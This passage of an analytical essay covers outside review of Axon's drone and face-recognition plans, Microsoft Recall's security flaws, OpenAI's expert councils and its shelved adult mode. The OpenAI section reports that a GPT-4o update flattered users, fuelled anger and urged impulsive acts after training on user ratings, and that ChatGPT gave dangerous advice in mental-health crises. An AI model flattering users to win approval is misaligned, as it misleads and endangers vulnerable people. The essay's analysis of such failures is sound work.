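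However, a board can resign only once, and afterwards the company no longer has to listen to the people who objected most. Threatening to resign might have been more useful than resigning. Friedman and Citron were still publicly undecided after the announcement, so Smith had probably not faced a clear threat beforehand. If he had known that nine of his twelve advisers would leave, he might have waited. A board could make the threat clear by agreeing in advance which breaches would cause its members to resign.

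### The new council and the drone maker

Axon announced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, in September 2022. Its members are community leaders, academics and advocates of restorative justice from the United States and Britain. They review a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. The old board couldn't examine everything either, but it chose to concentrate on AI and also gave Axon unsolicited advice.

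Axon calls the council independent, although an Axon executive vice-president led it, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). When the article appeared in September 2023, Axon's website had no reports or operating principles for the council, and the old board's reports had disappeared. Axon would not let journalists interview the council's members and would not say whether they were advising on armed drones. It has since published a report on the council's work in 2023.

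Axon remained interested in the drone after the pause. By January 2023 Smith was discussing it with teachers and school boards, and that month he announced partnerships with several drone companies. In July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can produce a bang as loud as a rifle shot to distract people. The purchase gave Axon some of the expertise needed for an armed drone, though that may not have been why it bought the company.

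A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon stop developing Taser drones. It complained that before the 2022 announcement Smith had not sought meaningful advice from the ethics board, a separate coalition of community leaders or the vice-president of community impact. If that is right, having a specialist among Axon's executives helped no more than having outside critics. Axon replied that drones and better handheld Tasers together might prevent up to 72% of fatal police shootings, but it did not share its analysis when The Markup asked about it.

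### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

On 2 December 2025 Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of body cameras that recognise faces. About 50 officers began wearing them the next day. The software looked for 6,341 people whom police had flagged as potentially dangerous or likely to escape, and another 724 wanted on serious warrants, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Police planned to run the trial in daylight until the end of the month. Officers did not learn of any matches while on patrol, because staff analysed them later at the station.

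Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch. He said face recognition had become much more accurate since 2019, and testing it abroad would help Axon develop safeguards, including for later evaluations in the United States. The trial's design partly supports him, since a wrong match could not send an officer after the wrong person. But the same design meant the trial couldn't show how officers would behave if the camera alerted them in the street, where the old board had expected much of the danger.

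Friedman said a pilot was a great idea in principle but this one lacked transparency and accountability. He wanted Axon to publish its evidence that the technology had improved, and he wanted local legislators to debate its use. He was applying the conditions his board had set in 2019, and on the public evidence Axon had not met them. Axon admitted that distance, lighting and camera angle could still make the software less accurate for people with darker skin. The watch list was also much broader than the short "most wanted" list the board had considered, since about nine in ten people on it were there because of a police flag, not a serious warrant.

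Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement. She said the police needed her approval before starting the trial, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The police said a trial did not require it. Much like the ethics board in 2022, McLeod learned of the plan too late to influence it, although she held a public office and could investigate.

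She was still reviewing the project in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026), while the Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, said it had no objections. By then, documents obtained by CBC News had shown that the software came from Corsight AI, an Israeli company. A fault had stopped all matching for a week, about a quarter of the planned trial, and the police had asked for three more weeks, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The police had not published results, so there was no public evidence of how often the system was right. Kate Robertson of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, called the project probably the riskiest police surveillance programme of its kind she had seen in Canada.

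### Why early access did not last

Early access seems to have worked best on products that nobody at the top of Axon was strongly attached to. The social media tool and the licence plate reader were ordinary features that Axon could change without giving up a larger ambition. But Smith had described the drone in a book in 2019, and Friedman called it "one of his dreams". Axon was probably much less likely to act on a warning about the drone than on one about the other products, however early the warning came.

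The access also depended on Axon's goodwill. Axon faced no penalty for breaking its promise to consult the board, and its decision on face recognition was explicitly temporary. The board had meant to judge when the technology was ready, but by 2025 the board no longer existed, and Axon made that judgement alone. The company could have made the 2019 conditions last longer by writing them into its contracts with police forces, or by promising to publish independent test results before any trial. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the board, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a "backstop", because a company can drop an ethical commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

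## Microsoft Recall: outside criticism that came after the announcement

Recall is a Windows feature that saves a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users can search for something they saw earlier, such as a red sofa on a shopping site. Microsoft kept Recall a closely guarded secret, according to the analyst Cherry (2024) in *Recall Recalled*, whereas Axon discussed the Taser drone with its ethics board for more than a year before telling the public. Outsiders began testing Recall only after Microsoft announced it in May 2024. Microsoft then rebuilt it, so it is possible to compare the versions from before and after outside testing.

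### From announcement to postponement

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024, along with Copilot+ PCs, a new line of computers with a chip for running AI models. Recall took up less than six minutes of an event that lasted over an hour, according to Thurrott's *What Did Microsoft Really Concede with Recall?*. Yusuf Mehdi, the executive who presented it, said Microsoft had built Recall with "responsible AI principles". The new PCs were due out with Recall on 18 June.

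Around the start of June, Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, published his findings in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*. He had got Recall running on a PC without the special chip about a week earlier. He found that Recall read the text in each screenshot and saved it to an ordinary database file without encrypting it. Microsoft had stressed that the data never left the PC and that Windows encrypted it there. But that encryption mainly protects the data on a stolen laptop, because Windows decrypts files for whoever is logged in, including any malware they have picked up.

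The file was also small, at about 90 kilobytes for several days of use, so an intruder could copy months of someone's reading and typing in seconds. Beaumont tried this on his own machine with common password-stealing malware. Microsoft's security software detected the malware but took over ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the malware had stolen his Recall data.

Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool that extracted Recall's data automatically, according to Help Net Security's *TotalRecall shows how easily data collected by Windows Recall can be stolen*. Journalists who tried an early build confirmed that the files were easy to find and read, according to Packet Storm's *Windows Recall Demands An Extraordinary Level Of Trust That Microsoft Hasn't Earned*.

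Microsoft announced changes to Recall on 7 June but still planned to release it on 18 June. On 13 June it dropped that date and said the feature would go first to members of the Windows Insider Program, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows. Windows Latest (2024) reported that Microsoft had also removed the Recall app from a test version of Windows.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) describes the June changes, and its *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (27 September 2024) describes the fuller redesign. Beaumont had made all four criticisms in the table.

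| Criticism | Change | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Recall was on unless the user turned it off | It is off unless the user turns it on | 7 June |
| Malware, or another user of the same PC, could open the data | The owner must sign in again to see anything, normally with a face or fingerprint | 7 June |
| The database was in plain text | Windows encrypts it, and later also isolates the programs that process it | 7 June and 27 September |
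| Recall recorded financial details | A filter tries to leave out card numbers, passwords and national ID numbers | 27 September |

Microsoft credited "customer feedback" without naming any critics, so the matches between criticisms and changes are based on content and timing. The first three matches are hard to doubt because Microsoft announced those changes about a week after Beaumont's post.

The largest piece of work was isolating the screenshots. Recall now handles them in a protected part of the computer's memory that even an administrator can't read, and a security chip guards the encryption keys.

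Microsoft only partly addressed one criticism. Beaumont had pointed out that Recall kept copies of messages after people deleted them, including messages set to disappear automatically. Users can now limit how long Recall keeps its screenshots, but the person who sent the message can't control this.

Windows Insiders got the preview on 22 November, first on PCs with Qualcomm chips and two weeks later on those with AMD or Intel chips, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). Microsoft made Recall generally available on 25 April 2025 but still labelled it a preview.

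### Who had reviewed the first version

In its June 2024 post, Microsoft reported that in "early internal testing" some people liked using Recall to find a presentation or go back over an online course, and others excluded certain apps. These findings about how colleagues used the feature don't show whether anyone had tried to break into it.

The September post lists three reviews. Microsoft's offensive security team spent months on design reviews and penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). An outside security company independently did the same kind of work, and staff assessed the feature's risks under Microsoft's responsible AI principles. Microsoft did not say when these reviews took place, so all of them could have happened between June and September.

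The original version of Recall probably did not go through professional attack testing, because testers would almost certainly have noticed a readable file that Beaumont found within about a week. Reviewers may also have reported the problem and been overruled, as Meta's child safety staff were over parental controls. Cherry concluded in July 2024 that Microsoft appeared to have developed Recall without any security review, but he seems to have been judging from the result. Beaumont had asked Microsoft to examine the internal decisions that led to the launch, but Microsoft has not published findings from any such examination.

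When Microsoft postponed Recall, it said it would make the feature widely available after hearing from Insiders, "as we typically do", so the original plan had skipped a usual step. Microsoft had called the planned June release a preview, but it would have gone to everyone who bought one of the new PCs. Outsiders could already try Recall on unsupported machines because its code was in test versions of Windows, but Microsoft had not invited them to.

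Microsoft's *Responsible AI and trustworthy innovation on Windows* (2025) describes pre-launch reviews and red teaming "with groups of experts" as part of the company's normal process. If Microsoft already worked that way in May 2024, the process failed with Recall, and it would be useful to know at which step.

### What testers and app makers found afterwards

The redesign fixed the worst problem. A journalist testing Recall for Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* could not open the new database or screenshot files. The filter for sensitive information was less reliable. It kept out the payment pages of two online shops but missed a card number typed into Notepad, a Social Security number on a loan application and card details on a web form he had made. He could also open Recall with a four-digit PIN instead of a face or fingerprint, and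 view his screenshots from another computer through remote-access software.

After the Insider preview, some users still found card numbers and personal emails in their saved screenshots around the time of the general release, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Rolls Recall Feature Out to General Public After Privacy Backlash*. The University of Pennsylvania's security office urged its administrators to disable Recall that month, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026).

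App makers also complained that Microsoft let web browsers mark private windows for Recall to ignore but gave other apps no such control. In May 2025 the encrypted messaging app Signal started making its window appear blank in every screenshot, using a Windows feature meant to stop people copying films. Signal's jlund (2025) admitted in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* that this could interfere with screen readers for blind users, but said that Microsoft had left Signal no other option. The browser Brave and the ad blocker AdGuard also began blocking Recall that summer, according to Engadget's *Brave and AdGuard now block Microsoft Recall by default*.

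The app makers could have told Microsoft this before launch if it had asked. A security team checking the encryption might not have thought of it, because the people at risk include those at the other end of a conversation, who may not own a Windows PC.

When Hagenah returned to Recall in 2026, he praised the encryption and the protected memory but found that the program that displays the pictures was outside the protected area. Once the owner had signed in, malware running under the same account could collect the decrypted contents from that program. He reported this to Microsoft on 6 March, and on 3 April the company closed the case, saying that the behaviour was within Recall's documented design, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

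Microsoft's argument is reasonable, since malware already running as the user can read most of that user's files anyway, but few people otherwise keep a record of everything they have looked at for months. Microsoft also said in 2024 that the new design "restricts attempts by latent malware" to take advantage of the owner's sign-in, which is how Hagenah's method works. The statement may be accurate, because "restricts" is weaker than "prevents", but many readers would have expected stronger protection.

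GeekWire reported that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall by April 2026, and cited a report that Microsoft was rethinking the feature. In October, TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* described an alternative in testing, the Context Vault, which users install themselves and which stores only what they choose to add. This would remove the automatic screenshots that many of the critics had objected to from the start.

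### Deputy security chiefs and executive pay

Recall was especially awkward for Microsoft because the company had just promised to put security first. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email accounts on its cloud service, including the US commerce secretary's. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government, reported in April 2024 that avoidable errors at Microsoft had allowed the intrusion and called the company's security culture inadequate.

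Microsoft responded on 3 May, less than three weeks before it announced Recall. It said it would put deputy chief information security officers into its product groups, under the company-wide security chief. They would share responsibility for security with the engineers and report on progress to senior leadership, which would review it weekly. The board of directors would get a quarterly review, and part of senior executives' pay would depend on security. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, told all staff to "do security" if they had to choose between it and another priority.

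Microsoft designed Recall before the deputies were in place, so it isn't a fair test of them. It does show how little an instruction from senior leadership can do for a nearly finished product. Nobody appears to have applied Nadella's rule to Recall until outsiders published their findings, even though he had promoted the feature himself.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress on 13 June, the day the company postponed Recall, that from July a third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's bonus would depend on security. That is an incentive, but probably a small one, because most of these executives' pay comes in shares. In the year to June 2024 Nadella received about $79 million, of which $5.2 million was his cash bonus. The bonus would have been about $10.7 million if he had not asked the board to reduce it because of the security failures. Even a third of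 that larger amount would have been about 4% of his pay.

Microsoft published its first progress report in September 2024, four days before the Recall redesign. It had appointed 13 deputies and said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on security. It had also removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive customer environments, both of which can give intruders a way in. In April 2025 it reported that five of its 28 security objectives were nearly complete and another 11 had seen significant progress.

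These figures are relevant to the 2023 break-in, since they mostly measure how well Microsoft protects its own systems. They are much less useful for judging whether a deputy can stop a badly designed product. Neither report states how many launches the deputies delayed or changed, or how often a product group overruled them. The main argument for placing a deputy inside a product group is that the deputy should hear about a feature like Recall early, but the reports give no example of this working.

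### Whether earlier critics would have caught the flaws

An outside security specialist with access to Recall in early 2024 would very probably have found the plain-text database, because Beaumont found it quickly, without Microsoft's help and on unsupported hardware. The specialist would very probably have noticed the default setting too, since anyone could see it during setup. The chance of detection in the formula for a review's value was therefore close to 1 for both flaws. Microsoft needed only someone whose job was to attack the feature and who saw it in time, and that person could have been an employee.

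Unlike the earlier problems, the filter's gaps and the weakness that Hagenah reported in 2026 were still there after months of internal testing, a review by an outside company and five months with Insiders. Microsoft's reply to Hagenah suggests that some reviewers may have known about the weakness and accepted it. Early review would probably have given Microsoft something like the 2025 version of Recall sooner, with the same faults.

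It is much harder to say whether Microsoft would have listened. The critics of June 2024 had news coverage and a working tool that anyone could download, while a consultant under a confidentiality agreement would have had only a report. Axon's board gave its advice on the drone in private, and Rick Smith went ahead anyway. Microsoft had more reason to listen than Smith did, because storing data in a plain-text file was an engineering fault it could repair without giving up the feature. But the repair would have threatened a launch date that PC manufacturers were also relying on.

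Recall is also only one case, and it attracted attention because it went wrong. If Microsoft showed another feature to outsiders early and fixed it quietly, there would have been no scandal to report. Only Microsoft has the records for a better comparison, which would take all the AI features it released over a few years and check whether those with early outside review needed fewer security repairs after they were announced.

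### What the late criticism cost

Recall reached the public 311 days after Microsoft's original planned release date. The last 154 of those days were the Insider preview, which Microsoft usually runs anyway, so that part of the delay is better attributed to the company's attempt to skip the preview. The remaining 157 days, about five months, are a rough upper estimate of the delay caused by finding the flaws late. If someone had raised Beaumont's objections by the end of 2023, and the redesign had taken as long as it did, it would have been ready for the June launch. It might well have taken less time, since engineers would have had less finished work to replace.

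Microsoft spent most of those five months changing the architecture. It announced the new default within about a week of Beaumont's post and expected to ship it eleven days later. That fits the software study described earlier, in which late fixes were not consistently more expensive. Moving the processing into protected memory was a much bigger job than changing the default.

There is no public figure for the financial cost. The new PCs went on sale without one of their most prominent features, and Microsoft lost some trust that the redesign did not win back. In *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default* (Sahib), Brave's head of privacy credited Microsoft for its improvements but blocked Recall anyway, partly because the "initial tone-deaf announcement" gave him little confidence in what would come next.

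## Expert advice on ChatGPT's behaviour and the shelved adult mode

Nobody with the right skills seems to have attacked Recall before Microsoft announced it. OpenAI had skilled people test an update to ChatGPT before launching it in April 2025, and some of them sensed something was wrong, but the company launched it anyway. Over the following year, OpenAI asked clinicians how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, and told a council of outside experts about its plan for erotic chats. OpenAI was free to ignore all of these people, but the clinicians changed the product far more than the others did.

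### The update that flattered users

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when it should have disagreed with them. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

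The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

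An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while users give them 0.6 and 0.9. If signals that share the users' taste make up a fraction w of the total score, the frank answer wins as long as

0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w > 0.4(1 − w) + 0.9w

which holds until w reaches about 0.57. Three changes that each add 0.2 to w would look harmless one at a time, and even in pairs, but all three together would train the model to flatter.

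Before a launch, OpenAI's staff do "vibe checks", long conversations with the new model to see how it behaves. The testers are experienced model designers, not psychologists. Some said this version "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the launch process did not include a test for it or use the company's research on emotional reliance.

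The model's scores on automated behaviour tests, however, were generally good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of their reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test deserved less weight than it got. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people would do well. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were a separate source of information. They had no fixed role in the decision. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, so a model that flatters ordinary users would pass them.

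OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them. It had made only five major updates of this kind in almost a year, so a short delay would have made little difference. The testers' unease alone was not enough reason to cancel the update, since testers probably feel uneasy about many harmless ones.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

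OpenAI then promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to try some updates on volunteers first, and said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations. The promise about qualitative evidence matters most, because it made a tester's judgement a valid reason to stop a launch. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, which is consistent with that promise whether or not anyone invoked it.

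### A study that led to no change for months

OpenAI's safety researchers, like its testers, had a relevant warning. In the autumn of 2024, they and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people who used it daily for a month. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The safety researchers suggested prompting users to take breaks during very long sessions, but were not sure how hard to press the product team.

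Some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. Their doubts were reasonable, since people who are already lonely or unhappy may use a chatbot more. But a reminder to take a break takes little work to add and is easy to remove, so it doesn't need strong evidence. OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports of serious harm to some users. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, The New York Times eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died.

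### Clinicians and conversations about distress

OpenAI hired a full-time psychiatrist in March 2025, Gizmodo reported. The company also drew on its Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 of them helped with the 3 October update to GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model.

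The clinicians wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, analysed the model's answers, rated their safety and commented on OpenAI's general approach. The company also worked with outside experts to check the written guides to good and bad answers that it uses to train and score the model. The clinicians could therefore affect the product without having to persuade an executive. Their advice also didn't threaten a launch, because OpenAI already wanted to fix the problem.

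Psychiatrists and psychologists then compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and earlier ones. The table shows their ratings alongside OpenAI's estimates for real conversations and its automated test scores.

| Subject of conversation | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings | Answers rated | Fewer undesired answers than August's GPT-5 in real use, by OpenAI's estimate | Automated score, August to October |
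|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% | 677 | 65% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 630 | 65% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 507 | about 80% | 50% to 97% |

OpenAI chose the conversations, defined a good answer and did all of this measuring itself. Language models did the automated scoring, so the most impressive figures involved the least human judgement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. Such tests are good at showing whether OpenAI has fixed known weaknesses, but they would probably miss new ones. The gains were much smaller on two existing self-harm tests, from 87% to 93% and from about 80% to 89%.

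The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, but they compare the update with an older model, so they can't confirm OpenAI's estimates for real use. OpenAI does not say in its account whether the raters knew which model had written each answer. If they did, they may have favoured the new one.

They also disagreed fairly often. Two clinicians reached the same verdict on an answer 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and a common way to correct for it is

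κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If clinicians call about half of the answers undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and κ would be between 0.42 and 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is too low to put much trust in one clinician's verdict on one answer, but the disagreement matters less for an average over 500 or more answers. If the disagreements were random, they would make the improvement look smaller than it was. If they reflect different schools of thought about, say, how firmly to contradict a delusion, the result depends on which clinicians OpenAI asked.

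Outside checks broadly suggest that ChatGPT improved but still had problems. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the MIT lab found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises, but still poor at handling feelings of addiction to chatbots. eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025) reported that December that psychologists at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK had found that the free version still gave troubling and sometimes dangerous advice. Experts cited by Gizmodo said the model could miss harmful patterns in long conversations. OpenAI said its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations, based on difficult test cases it had created itself.

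These results are compatible because a 65% reduction leaves about a third of the bad answers. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If the same share still applied, over 1.3 million people a week would have such conversations.

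### A council and a promise on the same day

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Its eight members were David Bickham, Mathilde Cerioli, Munmun De Choudhury, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, Sara Johansen, David Mohr, Andrew Przybylski and Robert Ross, who mostly study technology and mental health or child development. The council was to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

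OpenAI had already consulted some members individually about parental controls, including which ones to build first and how to word a message telling parents that their child might be in distress. The whole council had met once, the week before, mainly to get to know the teams it would advise. Belanger (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* that dozens of suicide prevention experts had urged OpenAI a month earlier to consult people in their field. De Choudhury had at least studied how well chatbots recognised suicidal behaviour, and found in 2023 that they recognised it only about half the time.

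Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman posted on X that ChatGPT would allow more adult content, including erotica. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less enjoyable for many users without mental health problems (Dataconomy, 2025). When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to R-rated films (Fortune, 2025).

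The post also surprised OpenAI's staff, according to Wall Street Journal reporting recounted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI had said publicly in May 2024 that it was exploring whether it could offer such content responsibly (Michigan Public, 2024), so it had 17 months to ask experts on emotional attachment before Altman publicly promised a December launch.

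### The council's objection

In December, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. The company first wanted to get better at predicting users' ages, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January. All eight members opposed it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to use the feature. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

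The unanimity is significant because OpenAI had chosen the members, and not all of them were hostile to chatbots as companions. De Choudhury had said that a bond with a machine could be better than no connection. Przybylski had co-written a study disputing the claim that internet access generally harms mental health. Axon's ethics board, by contrast, had split over the Taser drone.

OpenAI's age-prediction system at one point mistook about 12% of under-18s for adults. With about 100 million underage users a week, that error rate could have given as many as 12 million of them access to erotic chats. OpenAI could reduce the number by treating more users of uncertain age as minors, but that would lock out more adults.

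The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a different figure, an error rate of about 10% across all users. An overall error rate is a poor measure of child safety. If 100 million of 900 million users are minors, a system that classified everyone as an adult would be wrong about only 11% of users but would let in every child.

### Why OpenAI shelved the feature

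OpenAI postponed adult mode again in early March 2026. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work on higher priorities, such as the model's intelligence and personality, and still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. In mid-March Futurism, citing the Journal, reported that a launch was still expected in about a month. On 26 March, OpenAI confirmed that it had put the feature on hold indefinitely.

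OpenAI kept working towards a launch for about two months after the council's unanimous objection, while other problems accumulated. Engineers had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content and found it hard to reverse this safely. When they used training data with sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and according to The Next Web, their objection may have been the decisive one.

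OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. It was cutting side projects too, and in the same week it closed Sora, its video generator, which used a lot of computing power and earned little revenue. These cuts might have ended adult mode even if the council had approved of it.

The council may deserve some credit. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Emotional attachment was the council's main concern, and a poor return on investment or an unreliable filter would not explain the need for research on it. However, employees had raised similar worries about relationships, and a company dropping a product for commercial reasons may prefer to give a scientific reason.

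The other reason is publicity. The council's objection had no visible effect in January, when it was private. It became public in mid-March, and OpenAI announced the hold within about two weeks. Investors worried about the company's reputation now also had to consider a memorable phrase from one of its own advisers. The timing may be a coincidence, since the Journal's article also revealed the age-prediction errors. But if the council did affect the decision, it probably did so largely because its objection leaked, which can't be relied on to happen.

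The council seems to have contributed to the shelving of adult mode, but the feature would probably have stalled without it. Its warning about minors added little to what OpenAI already knew, because Simo had delayed the launch over age prediction a month before the January meeting. Its warning about dependence was more distinctive, but came too late to affect what Altman promised.

The council seems to have worked more easily with OpenAI on features the company already wanted. In February 2026 OpenAI said it was working closely with council members and the physician network on a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support. By June OpenAI's page listed only six members, and Johansen and Przybylski were not among them. OpenAI gave no reason there, so their absence is not evidence of a protest like the one at Axon.

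### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, also told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. Her team wrote the rules and safeguards for how people may use OpenAI's products. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a leave of absence.

OpenAI said Beiermeister had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. TechSpot, drawing on the Journal's sources, reports that a male colleague made the accusation. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". Futurism reported that, according to OpenAI, her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the company".

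The public evidence doesn't settle whether she lost her job for opposing adult mode. The timing looks suspicious because she left in the month the council objected, while OpenAI still planned to launch the feature. But her opposition doesn't rule out that she mistreated a colleague, and as far as is known, many other employees who had doubts about adult mode kept their jobs. It would help to know who investigated the colleague's complaint, and whether it came before or after she spoke against the feature. OpenAI faced the same suspicion that October, when it dismissed three safety researchers.

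Whatever the reason for her dismissal, she had not been senior enough to stop the plan. She ran the team responsible for the rules on sexual content, which made her the closest thing the feature had to a safety executive. Meta's safety staff had similarly failed to get parental controls for its companion chatbots.

In mid-2026 John Buckley, who had worked on child safety at Lego, Google and YouTube, joined OpenAI's product policy team to lead child safety policy, according to People Matters' *OpenAI's latest leadership hire isn't an engineer*.

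### Where the feature stands

Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The feature still appears to be on hold. OpenAI had discussed cancelling it by March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, but has not done so.

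In August OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with stronger protections. In October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had tested this version and found that its guardrails did not work as promised. This finding seems to support the council's doubts about protecting minors, although the test did not involve erotic chats.

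The same month, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They also alleged that OpenAI designs ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that this reinforces delusions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). If the case goes to trial, the vague unease that a few testers felt in April 2025 could be used as evidence of what the company knew.

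## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's clinicians and its well-being council saw the conversations and plans the company brought to them. A few outside evaluators now see far more, including models still in training and figures the companies keep from the public. These evaluators can't stop a release, and their influence depends on what a company lets them find out and publish. In the autumn of 2026, evaluators and companies were still arguing about both.

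### From a hospital app to tests of finished models

In an early experiment in 2016, DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, appointed nine prominent outsiders as independent reviewers of its health division. DeepMind Health was developing Streams, an app that alerts hospital doctors to kidney injuries. The reviewers were unpaid but had a budget to hire experts, and they published annual reports in 2017 and 2018. The second report pressed DeepMind Health to be clearer about its business model and its ties to Alphabet. The panel belonged to a division that Google was free to reorganise, and it ended after Google announced in November 2018 that it would absorb the Streams team.

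Developers of large language models mostly began by giving outsiders only brief access to a finished or nearly finished model before launch. In 2024 critics complained that the laboratories barely did even that. A staff member of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, said that METR was limited more by the laboratories' willingness to share access and information than by its own capacity or expertise. METR also worried that people would mistakenly think it officially oversaw the laboratories and would raise the alarm if it saw something bad.

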